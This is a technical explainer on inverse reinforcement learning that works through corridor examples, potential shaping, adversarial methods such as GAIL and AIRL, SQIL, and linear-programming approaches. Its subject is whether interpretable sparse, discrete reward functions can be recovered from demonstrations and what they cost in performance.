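# Learning interpretable sparse and discrete reward functions from demonstrations, and what performance they cost

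## Rewards, demonstrations, and what "sparse" and "discrete" mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation, or to each step from one situation to the next, and a learning agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Engineers use IRL in driving, robotics and route planning, where showing good behaviour is often easier than writing a formula for it. Most current methods return a neural network that nobody can read and that gives a slightly different number to nearly every situation. A smaller body of work seeks readable reward functions, such as a few nonzero entries, a short formula, a decision tree or a program. It is an open question how much of the expert's purpose such a reward captures, and how much performance an agent loses by training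 on it.

### One small task

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a charging dock in cell 5. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the cell number. An *action* is a move the robot can make, here left or right. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which in general gives a probability for each action in each state. The reward function gives 1 for the step into the dock and 0 for every other step, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock.

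The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. A reward that comes after t earlier steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and heads straight for the dock arrives on its fourth step and gets a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that turns back once on the way arrives on its sixth step and gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

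### Working backwards from demonstrations

In the inverse problem, the reward function is unknown, and the method starts from *demonstrations*, which are sequences of states, with or without actions, recorded from an expert. It has to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least likely.

*Behavioural cloning* imitates an expert more directly, by training a policy to predict the expert's action in each state, without a reward function. Small errors then lead the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no data, and the errors compound. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to drive across a city. A cloned policy copies a right turn at a particular junction and can fail at a junction missing from the demonstrations. An inferred reward might instead capture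 a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which applies at any junction.

Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Each method therefore adds a criterion for choosing among the reward functions that fit.

**Maximum-entropy IRL** picks, among all the distributions over trajectories that agree with the demonstrations on certain measured totals, the one that is otherwise most random. In an environment without chance this gives

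p(trajectory) ∝ exp(return of the trajectory).

In the corridor, the direct route is exp(0.729 − 0.590) ≈ 1.15 times as probable as the six-step route. If the reward at the dock is 10 instead of 1, the ratio rises to about 4. Scaling up the reward makes no difference to a perfect optimiser, but in this model it means the expert takes the better route more consistently. When chance affects the next state, the model also has to include the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the original 2008 version then has a risk-seeking bias, because it treats chance in the environment as part of the randomness to maximise. The later "causal" version counts only the randomness of the policy.

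The classic form of the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s, a), where each feature φ is a measurement that somebody chose in advance. To fit the weights, the method maximises the probability of the demonstrations, and the gradient is simple:

gradient for w_k = expert's total of feature k − learner's total of feature k.

Both totals are discounted averages per episode, and the learner's total comes from the policy that the current weights produce. Suppose the corridor has two features, "steps into the dock" and "takes a step". The expert's totals are 0.729 and 3.439. A learner that turns back once has totals of 0.590 and 4.686. The gradient is then +0.139 for docking and −1.247 for stepping, so the update slightly raises the reward for docking and adds a penalty for every step, which the hidden reward did not have.

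The algorithm solves for the policy, computes its totals and adjusts the weights, repeating these steps until the totals match. The classic version needs a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, so it works only on small problems. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network and estimate the totals from sampled trajectories.

**Adversarial reward learning** avoids solving the whole task again for each change of the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced GAIL, proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert does. A classifier can measure how far a learner is from that. This classifier, the *discriminator*, outputs a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a step came from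 the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use D for the opposite probability.) Training is a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these steps from the expert's.
3. Convert D into a reward, improve the policy on it, and go back to the start.

GAIL converts the discriminator's output D into a reward using r = −log(1 − D). The other standard choice is r = log D − log(1 − D), from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a step is four times as common in the demonstrations as in the learner's behaviour, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.8, and the step earns 1.61 under GAIL and 1.39 under AIRL. Once the step is equally common in both, D is 0.5, and the step earns 0.69 under GAIL and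 0 under AIRL.

That last case matters for anyone who hopes to keep the reward. At the optimum GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so, as Fu and colleagues point out, it is no use as a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, likewise warn that GAIL's rewards might not correspond to a true reward, though they serve to match the expert's behaviour. AIRL gets round this by building the policy's own action probability π(a|s) into the discriminator:

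D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)).

D can now converge to 0.5 while the learned function f still ranks the actions. AIRL also splits f into a reward g and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), and keeps only g.

Some properties of a discriminator reward come from its formula rather than from the expert. GAIL's formula for converting the discriminator's output into a reward always gives a positive value, so a policy can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such design choices. On tasks where long episodes go with good behaviour, GAIL's formula did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for how episodes end. They suspect that this bias, more than imitation, drove much of the learning.

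### Sparse over states, sparse in terms, discrete

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and writers often conflate both with a third property, discreteness. A reward is *sparse over states* if it is zero in all but a few states or steps. It is *sparse in terms* if it uses few features or coefficients, though it may be nonzero everywhere. It is *discrete* if it takes only a few distinct values. The corridor reward has all three properties, and so does the reward in a 16-state test problem of Fu and colleagues, which gives 1.0 for acting in one of the states. The differences between the properties are therefore hard to see in toy examples.

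On an open factory floor, where the robot's position varies continuously, the properties come apart:

| Reward | Sparse over states | Sparse in terms | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| On docking, a weighted sum of 30 measurements of the manoeuvre; otherwise 0 | yes | no | no |
| Minus the distance to the dock, in metres | no | yes | no |
| A neural network's score for the camera image, rounded to +1 or −1 | no | no | yes |

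Sparsity in terms also depends on which features are available. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most of this rule takes very few terms if "checkmate" is a feature, but no short formula can express it if the features only record which piece stands on which square.

A reward can have all of these properties and still not be readable. For example, a reward could be 1 whenever a certain unit inside an image-recognition network exceeds a threshold, which happens in one frame out of ten thousand, and 0 otherwise. This reward has a single term and two values and is almost always zero, but a reader learns nothing from it without knowing what the unit responds to. Having few terms helps only if the reader knows what they mean. A reward equal to minus the distance to the dock is readable by anyone, even though it is nonzero nearly everywhere and takes infinitely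 many values.

### SQIL: a sparse, discrete reward with no goal in it

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), short for soft Q imitation learning, shows the same gap in a real method. It skips reward learning and gives a constant reward of 1 for taking a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state, and 0 for everything else. The learner trains on samples drawn repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. SQIL fills the buffer with the demonstrations, labelled 1, adds the learner's own steps, labelled 0, and draws half of every training batch from each group. Value then spreads backwards from the demonstrated states to the states that lead to them, so a learner that has strayed has an incentive to return.

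In the corridor, one demonstration produces four rewards of 1, one for each move to the right. Nothing in these rewards identifies reaching the dock as the goal. An expert who went to cell 5 to look out of a window would have produced the same rewards, and if someone moved the dock to cell 1, the function would still reward moving right.

The labels also depend on whether the expert or the learner took the step, so the reward is not strictly a fixed function of state and action. When the learner reproduces an expert step exactly, SQIL stores the copy with a reward of 0. The effective reward for imitating the expert therefore falls as the learner improves, though with the default settings it never drops below one half.

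Reddy and colleagues derive the scheme from behavioural cloning. They write the cloned policy in terms of action values Q(s, a), from which one can work out an implied reward,

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

They then add a penalty on the squared size of this implied reward, over both the demonstrated steps and the learner's own. The gradient of the resulting objective is proportional to SQIL's update plus one extra term, which penalises the value of the starting state. Sparsity here is an assumption that regularises the imitation, and the method is not designed to find where the task's reward lies.

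SQIL still works well. In a car-racing game, the demonstrations began with the car parallel to the track, and Reddy and colleagues started the learners at right angles to it. SQIL averaged 375 points on the game's score against the expert's 480, while cloning got −45 and GAIL −97. In a lunar-landing game that began from a position absent from the demonstrations, SQIL succeeded in 89% of episodes, GAIL in 67%, cloning in 7% and the expert in 93%. The experiments used only three and five random seeds, but the gaps are large. A high score for the trained agent is thus poor evidence that the reward contains the expert's goal. Reddy and colleagues describe SQIL as a method that learns no reward function, and they leave recovering the expert's reward to future work.

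### What a readable reward is for

SQIL's constant rewards would be enough if imitation were the only aim. One reason to infer a reward is compactness. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, argued that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. The largest real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It reportedly improved routes by 16 to 24% on its developers' measure, but it has 360 million parameters, too many for a person to check by eye.

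The most obvious use of a readable reward is to check it against what the task requires before any agent trains on it. If the fitted weight on "takes a step" in the corridor formula were positive, a reader would immediately see that the formula rewards the robot for taking extra steps. If the reward were a network, the same fault would show up only later, as odd behaviour.

A readable reward can also be edited. Demonstrations reflect habits and circumstances that nobody wants to preserve, such as drivers avoiding a street that was closed during the recording. If the reward has a separate term for that street, an engineer can delete it. If the reward is a neural network, the engineer usually collects new demonstrations and retrains it.

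A learned reward can also be reused when the environment changes. Economists rely on this when they estimate people's preferences under one set of rules and predict behaviour under another. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences about cars under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then used them to predict the effect of lower rates. They also describe a robotics experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, whereas AIRL's reward allowed it to learn a new crawling gait.

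AIRL's reward in that experiment was a neural network, so a reward can still work after the agent's body changes without being readable. AIRL is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only if the environment is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Outside those conditions, a user of the network has to retrain an agent to see whether the reward still works. With a readable reward, the user can first check for terms that depend on whatever is about to change.

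## Why rewards learned from demonstrations come out dense and hard to read

A method that learns a reward from demonstrations can return a different number for every step, even if the expert was trained on a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. This is largely because many rewards explain the same behaviour, and most of them contain no zeros. Adversarial training also makes the learned reward depend on the policy being trained, and neural networks tend to use every input they are given.

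### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A recorded movement reveals little about the reward behind it. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) illustrate this with an agent that may move from A to B because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a whole family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add the following term to the reward for a step from s to s′:

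γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called *potential shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. Ng and his co-authors proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Fu and colleagues restate the result and point out that no other added term is guaranteed to do so when the environment's dynamics are unknown.

In the proof, the potential of each state after the start enters the return twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. This leaves only −Φ(start), which no policy can affect. The potential has to be 0 in states that end the episode, a condition that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes in its definition. Otherwise the last arrival has no departure to cancel it, and the agent gets an extra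 reward or penalty for finishing.

Take a corridor of four cells with the charging dock in cell 4, and let γ = 0.9. The robot can move left or right from cells 1, 2 and 3, and a move left from cell 1 runs into the wall and leaves the robot where it was. Entering the dock pays 1 and ends the episode. Of the six possible steps, one has a reward. Now add shaping with Φ = (1, 2, 3, 0):

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
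|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right from cell 3, into the dock | 1 | −2 |
| Left from cell 1, into the wall | 0 | −0.1 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | −1.2 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the entry for docking is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −2. All six values are now nonzero and different, but the best policy is still to go right. From cell 1, the return for the direct route falls from 0.81 to 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.19, and the return for pushing against the wall forever falls from 0 to −1. Both returns drop by 1, the potential of cell 1, so their order stays the same. Someone who read the shaped column without knowing about the shaping would conclude that the robot should avoid the dock, because docking has the lowest reward in the table.

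Ng's result concerns experts who always choose the best action. Maximum-entropy methods assume instead that the expert chooses better actions more often, as if it collected a bonus for randomness along with its reward. For such *entropy-regularised* policies, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards that fit. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function ν that gives a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π optimal and makes ν(s) the expected return from each state s, bonus included. With the weight on randomness set to 1, it is

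r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s).

Any two rewards of this form differ only by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. The demonstrations determine π but give no information about ν, so collecting more of them only improves the estimate of π. In the corridor, the reward consists of six numbers. The policy supplies three, one probability for each cell where the robot has a choice, and the other three are free. In general, there is one free number per state, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same conclusion for any single expert.

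Nothing in the formula favours zeros. The simplest choice is ν = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to log π(a|s). If the robot goes right with probability 0.9 in every cell, each step right gets −0.105 and each step left gets −2.303, so no entry is zero. An entry is exactly zero only if ν satisfies a particular equation, and a ν chosen for any other reason will almost never satisfy it. Even when the expert's reward is sparse, it is only one of many rewards the formula allows, and almost all the others are dense.

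Some common ways of choosing a single reward even favor nonzero values. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses least squares to make the choice. A simple version of this approach picks, from all the shaped versions of the original corridor reward, the one with the smallest sum of squares. That reward has six nonzero values, ranging from −0.114 to 0.047, instead of the single 1 at the dock, because squaring penalizes one large value more than several small ones.

 

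Rewards are ambiguous in other ways besides shaping. Skalse and colleagues show that when the next state is random, reward can be moved from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same, and that an impossible step can have any reward. They also argue that ambiguity is often harmless, since an engineer who only wants a policy can use any reward that fits the demonstrations if they all lead to the same policy. But the choice matters to someone who wants to read the reward, because equivalent rewards can suggest opposite purposes, as the original and shaped columns of the table do.

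*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists "degenerate or sparse rewards" among the solutions to avoid, because some of them fail to separate the demonstrated behaviour from worse behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case. Sparsity is a useful criterion only for choosing among rewards that already explain why the expert did one thing and not another.

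### A discriminator's output depends on the learner

In adversarial reward learning with AIRL's conversion and an ideal, unrestricted discriminator, the reward for a step is the logarithm of the ratio of the step's share of the expert's steps to its share of the learner's.

In the four-cell corridor, an expert that walks straight to the dock takes three steps right, each a third of its total. One learner turns back once from cell 2 and needs five steps, two of which are the step right from cell 1. The reward for that step is log(0.333/0.4) ≈ −0.18, and the other two steps right get 0.51 each. Another learner bumps into the wall once and then walks straight to the dock, so each step right is a quarter of its steps and gets log(0.333/0.25) ≈ 0.29. The reward for the step right from cell 1 therefore changes from negative to positive with the learner, even though the expert is the same.

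The reward is based on the ratio of how often the demonstrator takes a step to how often the learner does. As the learner improves, the reward for every step approaches zero, whether or not the step matters for the task, leaving mostly small differences and noise. If neither takes a step, the ratio is undefined and the network's reward for it is arbitrary.

AIRL's modified discriminator avoids this flattening. But Fu and colleagues show that if its learned function can depend on both state and action, it converges to log π(a|s) for the expert's policy, which is the closed-form reward with ν = 0. Cao and colleagues observe that a constant ν amounts to assuming a short-sighted expert that values each action for its own sake. Such a reward describes how the expert acts in one environment but not the goal behind those actions.

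Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on a 16-state problem in which only one state gives a reward. When they restricted the learned reward to a function of the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they let it depend on the action too, AIRL returned a dense, shaped reward. They then changed the transitions and trained new policies on each reward. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while policies trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions. In a maze whose wall had moved, state-action rewards also sent the agent along the old, now blocked route.

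The restriction works because a shaping term depends on the next state, and therefore usually on the action. But the learned reward is still a neural network in any problem too large for a table.

### Training does not favour simple networks

A reward network is trained to explain the demonstrations or to separate the expert from the learner, so any input that improves the fit even a little gets some weight. The usual penalty on squared weights shrinks them but makes few exactly zero. The objective also doesn't penalize the number of distinct reward values, so a network with continuous outputs will generally give slightly different scores to slightly different states.

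Some methods penalize steep changes in the learned reward to make it smoother. A function with a limited slope cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a goal region, so it has to climb across the neighbouring states. Those states then receive intermediate rewards that the expert's own reward did not contain.

Dense rewards also give the learner feedback after every step, and Fu and colleagues note that shaped rewards can speed up training in the environment where they were learned. A developer who compares methods by how well their policies train therefore has little reason to prefer a sparse reward.

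### What trained reward networks respond to

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They trained each network to predict the true reward on steps taken by an expert policy, rather than using IRL, which is a much harder problem. Neither shaping nor a changing discriminator can therefore explain the faults they found.

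The researchers used two kinds of *saliency map*, a picture of which parts of an input affect the output most. One measures how the predicted reward responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and the other measures how it responds to blurring one patch of the image at a time. They used the maps to guess what a network might be computing, then tested these guesses with inputs they made by hand.

In a small gridworld, a goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. Computing this reward correctly requires finding the goal in the image before the step and checking whether the agent covers it in the image afterwards. A saliency map showed that the reward network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and his co-authors guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none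 is. This shortcut works during training because the agent hides the goal block when it reaches it.

The handmade inputs supported the guess. The network gave a reward close to 1 with the goal removed, close to 0 with two goals and the agent standing on one of them, and a large negative number with many goals. On its training data this reward was sparse over states and close to discrete, but it still followed the wrong rule, and its values alone would not have revealed the mistake.

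The mistake did not always affect performance. In a version of the gridworld with two goals, the true reward was 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere, while the network gave about 0 on a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. Reaching a goal was still the best outcome, so policies trained on the two rewards had almost identical returns. Michaud and colleagues describe a case in which the shortcut would fail completely. If some object made all the goals vanish, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object.

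They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mainly on the score display. The display changes the moment a player earns a point, so the network could detect a reward without recognising anything else in the game. In Breakout the display changes one time step too late to help, and the network relied on the ball's position.

Removing the score display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, but the effect on trained agents was less clear. With the display, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, which is 41% of the 1,746 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. Without it, the scores were 540 and 934, or 58%. These are single figures with no measure of spread, so the higher percentage may be due to chance, but the learned reward was clearly still of some use without its most salient input.

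Saliency maps treat every change in a reward's output as equally important, which is a basic weakness. Multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes every output without affecting the policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the policy completely, even though few outputs change. Shaping also changes outputs without affecting the policy, so fair comparisons between rewards have to remove it first. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can reveal faults in a reward but cannot show that it has none.

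### Spurious features in demonstrations

A feature is *spurious* if it correlates with good behaviour in the data but isn't a reason for it. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A method might learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the driver brakes because of the traffic.

Demonstrations from several experts add another source of such errors. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, built a gridworld with a sparse true reward and three groups of experts, each taking a different route from one corner to the opposite one. The groups were very unequal in size, and the rarest route had at most three demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data overfitted to the recorded routes and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward.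 Adding a penalty on squared weights did not fix this.

For each group separately, their own remedy measures the gap between the experts' feature totals and the model's predicted totals, and penalises the square of that gap. A feature that appears in only one group's route cannot match all the groups at once, so training moves the network towards features that the groups share. The resulting reward accounted for all three routes, but it was still shaped, so removing spurious features did not recover the sparse reward that generated the data.

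Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested the penalty on five simulated walking and running tasks. They learned rewards from ten demonstrations per task, changed physical properties such as body mass and friction, and then trained new policies. Across different changes in body mass, the penalty improved results on three of the five tasks and did not hurt the other two. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each task from the best performers, so the reported gain is probably somewhat larger than a user would see.

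Kim and colleagues point out that fitting rewards by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is not best. They tested this in a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, and measured how far the true best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. For maximum-entropy IRL, this shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 as the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20. Their own method, which uses a stated limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, reduced it from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum-entropy IRL could not use the missing information that the extra demonstrations contained because it rewarded common behaviour.

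### What a readable form can fix

Replacing the network with a readable form directly limits how complex the reward can be. A formula with three terms cannot spread small weights over thousands of pixels, and a decision tree with four leaves, each holding one number, can return at most four values.

A reward made of short, readable rules can still rely on spurious features. "No goal is visible" is a shorter rule than the correct one, so a search for short rules might well select it. A decision tree could also split on something like a dashboard light. But a reader can see such a rule and object to it, without having to guess it from a saliency map and test that guess with handmade images.

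The reward depends on the learner because of how it is trained, so changing the reward's form does not remove the dependence. The output of a small decision tree used as a discriminator will also flatten as the learner's behavior approaches the expert's. To avoid this, a method has to fit the readable reward to a fixed target, such as the probability of the demonstrations.

Preferring rewards with few nonzero entries reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. This preference rules out the shaped column in the corridor table, but the potential Φ = (1, 1, 1, 0) turns the original reward into 0 for entering the dock and −0.1 for every other step. This new reward also has only two values and fits in one sentence. The original reads as a goal of reaching the dock and the new one as a goal of not wasting time, yet both lead to exactly the same behaviour in this corridor.

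The original reward and the step penalty lead to different behavior if someone replaces the wall beside cell 1 with a stairwell, and falling down it ends the episode. Under the original reward, a robot in cell 1 still walks to the dock, for a return of 0.81 against 0 for the fall. Under the step penalty, the fall has a return of −0.1 and the walk has a return of −0.1 − 0.09 = −0.19, so the robot goes down the stairwell.

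A recording of the expert in the corridor with the stairwell would settle which reward is correct. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two entropy-regularised experts share a reward but face sufficiently different transitions or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In practice the policies are estimates, and when the two environments are too similar, small errors in them can cause large errors in the reward.

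## Finding the reward with the fewest nonzero entries

Recording the expert in a second environment is often impossible, so choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations requires another criterion. Several methods choose the sparsest reward, which means the fewest states with a reward, the fewest changes of reward over time, or the fewest forbidden states, depending on the method.

### The linear programme of Ng and Russell

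Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed the oldest of these methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves this kind of problem, called a *linear programme*, quickly.

The unknown is a vector R with one reward per state. The method takes as given the expert's action in every state and, for each action a, a table Pₐ whose row i holds the probabilities of the next states from state i. Let P* be the same table for the expert's own actions. If the expert carries on as usual, the return V from each state satisfies V = R + γP*V, and therefore

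V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R.

The values are thus linear in the unknown rewards. The expert's behaviour is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies these *optimality constraints*, so the programme also needs a reason to prefer one solution to another. It chooses R to maximise

Σᵢ minₐ [(P*(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP*)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

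subject to the optimality constraints and to |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max for every state i. Here P(i) is row i of a table, and the minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take.

The first term is the *margin*, which measures how much better the expert's action is than the second-best one in each state. The second term is a penalty, where ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards and λ sets its weight. Doubling R doubles both terms, so without the bound R_max, any reward with a positive score could be scaled up without limit. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a few extra variables and linear inequalities can replace them.

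Penalising the number of nonzero entries directly would fit the aim better, but that problem is hard to solve in general. The penalty λ‖R‖₁ is a workable substitute. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, explains that it encourages a reward that is nonzero in only a few states. Unlike a penalty on squared rewards, it increases by λ per unit however small the entry is. It is an imperfect substitute because it penalises two entries of 0.4 less than one entry of 1.

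### The solution on four cells

Consider four cells in a row, with the goal in cell 4. This time the robot gets a reward for being in a cell, and it can leave the goal after reaching it. A move into the wall at either end leaves the robot where it was. The expert always moves right, so it stays in cell 4 once it gets there. Let γ = 0.9, with every reward between −1 and 1.

Staying in cell 4 gives V₄ = R₄ + 0.9V₄, so V₄ = 10R₄. Working backwards, V₃ = R₃ + 9R₄, V₂ = R₂ + 0.9R₃ + 8.1R₄ and V₁ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 0.81R₃ + 7.29R₄. Left is the only alternative to right, so the margin in each cell is the difference between two of these values:

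| Cell | Value after right minus value after left | In terms of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V₂ − V₁ | −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.09R₃ + 0.81R₄ |
| 2 | V₃ − V₁ | −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 0.19R₃ + 1.71R₄ |
| 3 | V₄ − V₂ | −R₂ − 0.9R₃ + 1.9R₄ |
| 4 | V₄ − V₃ | −R₃ + R₄ |

The optimality constraints require all four margins to be at least 0. Adding them up gives the objective:

−2R₁ − 1.8R₂ − 1.62R₃ + 5.42R₄ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃| + |R₄|).

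Each entry has its own term, so one can choose the entries separately and check the constraints afterwards. Lowering R₁ from 0 to −1, for example, adds 2 to the margin and costs λ, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 2. The same reasoning for the other cells gives the full solution, and every row satisfies the constraints:

| λ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.62 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 10.84 |
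| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9.22 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.42 |
| 2 to 5.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.42 |
| above 5.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ rises, each entry stays at its bound until λ reaches that entry's threshold, then drops straight to zero rather than shrinking gradually. The solution here is therefore discrete as well as sparse. In larger problems, an optimality constraint can hold an entry at an intermediate value.

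The first and fourth rows lead to the same behaviour. Doubling the fourth row and subtracting 1 from every entry gives the first, and subtracting a constant everywhere is potential shaping with a constant potential. But the first row appears to penalise three cells as well as reward one, while the fourth rewards only the goal.

Counting nonzero entries is not enough to single out the reward in the fourth row. A reward of −1 in cell 1, the starting point, and 0 elsewhere also has one nonzero entry and satisfies the constraints, although it makes left and right equally good in cells 3 and 4. The fourth-row reward is chosen because it has the larger margin. Rewarding the goal gives a total margin of 5.42, while penalising cell 1 gives only 2.

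### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, the margin dominates, and the programme puts a reward on every state that widens the gap even slightly. If λ is too large, the programme sets the reward to zero everywhere, which is useless. The useful range in the corridor is 2 to 5.42, but in a larger problem nobody knows the range in advance.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives a formula for λ_max, the value of λ at which the zero reward becomes optimal. With two actions, λ_max is the largest absolute coefficient in the margin, which is 5.42 in the corridor. With more actions, the margin has a kink at R = 0, where more than one slope is possible. Each possible slope has a largest absolute coefficient, and λ_max is the smallest of these.

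To get the sparsest useful reward, Zhu and his co-authors set λ just below this value. They find the value by bisection, which is easier than evaluating the formula. Their program solves the problem with λ at the midpoint of an interval. If the answer is zero, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the interval; otherwise, it becomes the new lower end. In the corridor, starting with the interval from 0 to 10, the program would try 5, 7.5, 6.25, 5.625 and 5.3125, narrowing the interval around 5.42.

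The code for this search also forbids negative rewards. In the corridor, that restriction alone leaves the goal as the only nonzero entry, even with λ = 0. It would be a poor choice for an expert who mainly wants to avoid something.

The rest of the paper restates the original programme so that a user can type it almost directly into CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation. In a *convex* problem every local optimum is a global one, a guarantee that most later IRL methods lack. Zhu and colleagues intend the restated programme for psychologists and neuroscientists, who may base a series of analyses on one inferred reward and need to be able to reproduce it. But convexity doesn't guarantee a unique reward. With λ exactly 2 in the corridor, every R₁ between −1 and 0 gets the same best score.

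On a 16 × 16 grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction, the programme took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means the same direction, and a random reward would score about 0). The optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of the cells.

The original programme has trouble when the expert changes goals, because zero may be the only reward that makes conflicting actions all optimal. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the recording into segments and impose the optimality constraints only on the states visited in each. They tested this on a simulated snake chasing a reward that jumps to a new cell of a 48 × 48 grid each time the snake reaches it. The method located all 48 rewards in less than half a second. The test was easy because they supplied the times of the jumps and each segment ends where the snake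 collects its reward, so reading off each segment's last cell would probably have worked too.

### Rewards that change over time

Shehab and colleagues use a search for sparsity to find when an agent's reward changes. Their example is an agent that explores, becomes thirsty and goes to find water, then heads home. They assume an entropy-regularised expert with a known policy for each time step, and allow a different reward at every step. The rewards that fit then have the closed form given by Cao and colleagues, with a separate free function ν for each time step. This form is linear, so they search over the solutions of a system of linear equations.

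One version looks for the reward that changes at the fewest time steps, counting small and large changes equally. Such counts are usually hard to minimise, but a greedy algorithm solves this one exactly. The algorithm starts at the end of the episode and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout. When no single reward can, it records a switch and starts a new interval.

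Being greedy does not worsen the result here, for two reasons. If one reward explains an interval, it also explains any part of it, so stopping early never helps. And whether one reward can explain an interval does not depend on what comes after it, because adding the same shaping term throughout the interval can compensate for any difference in later values. Bisection finds each switch, and each test only requires solving linear equations.

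This method makes changes in the reward sparse, but the reward within each interval may still be dense and shaped. The sparse changes help a reader see when the agent's purpose shifted, but not what the purpose was.

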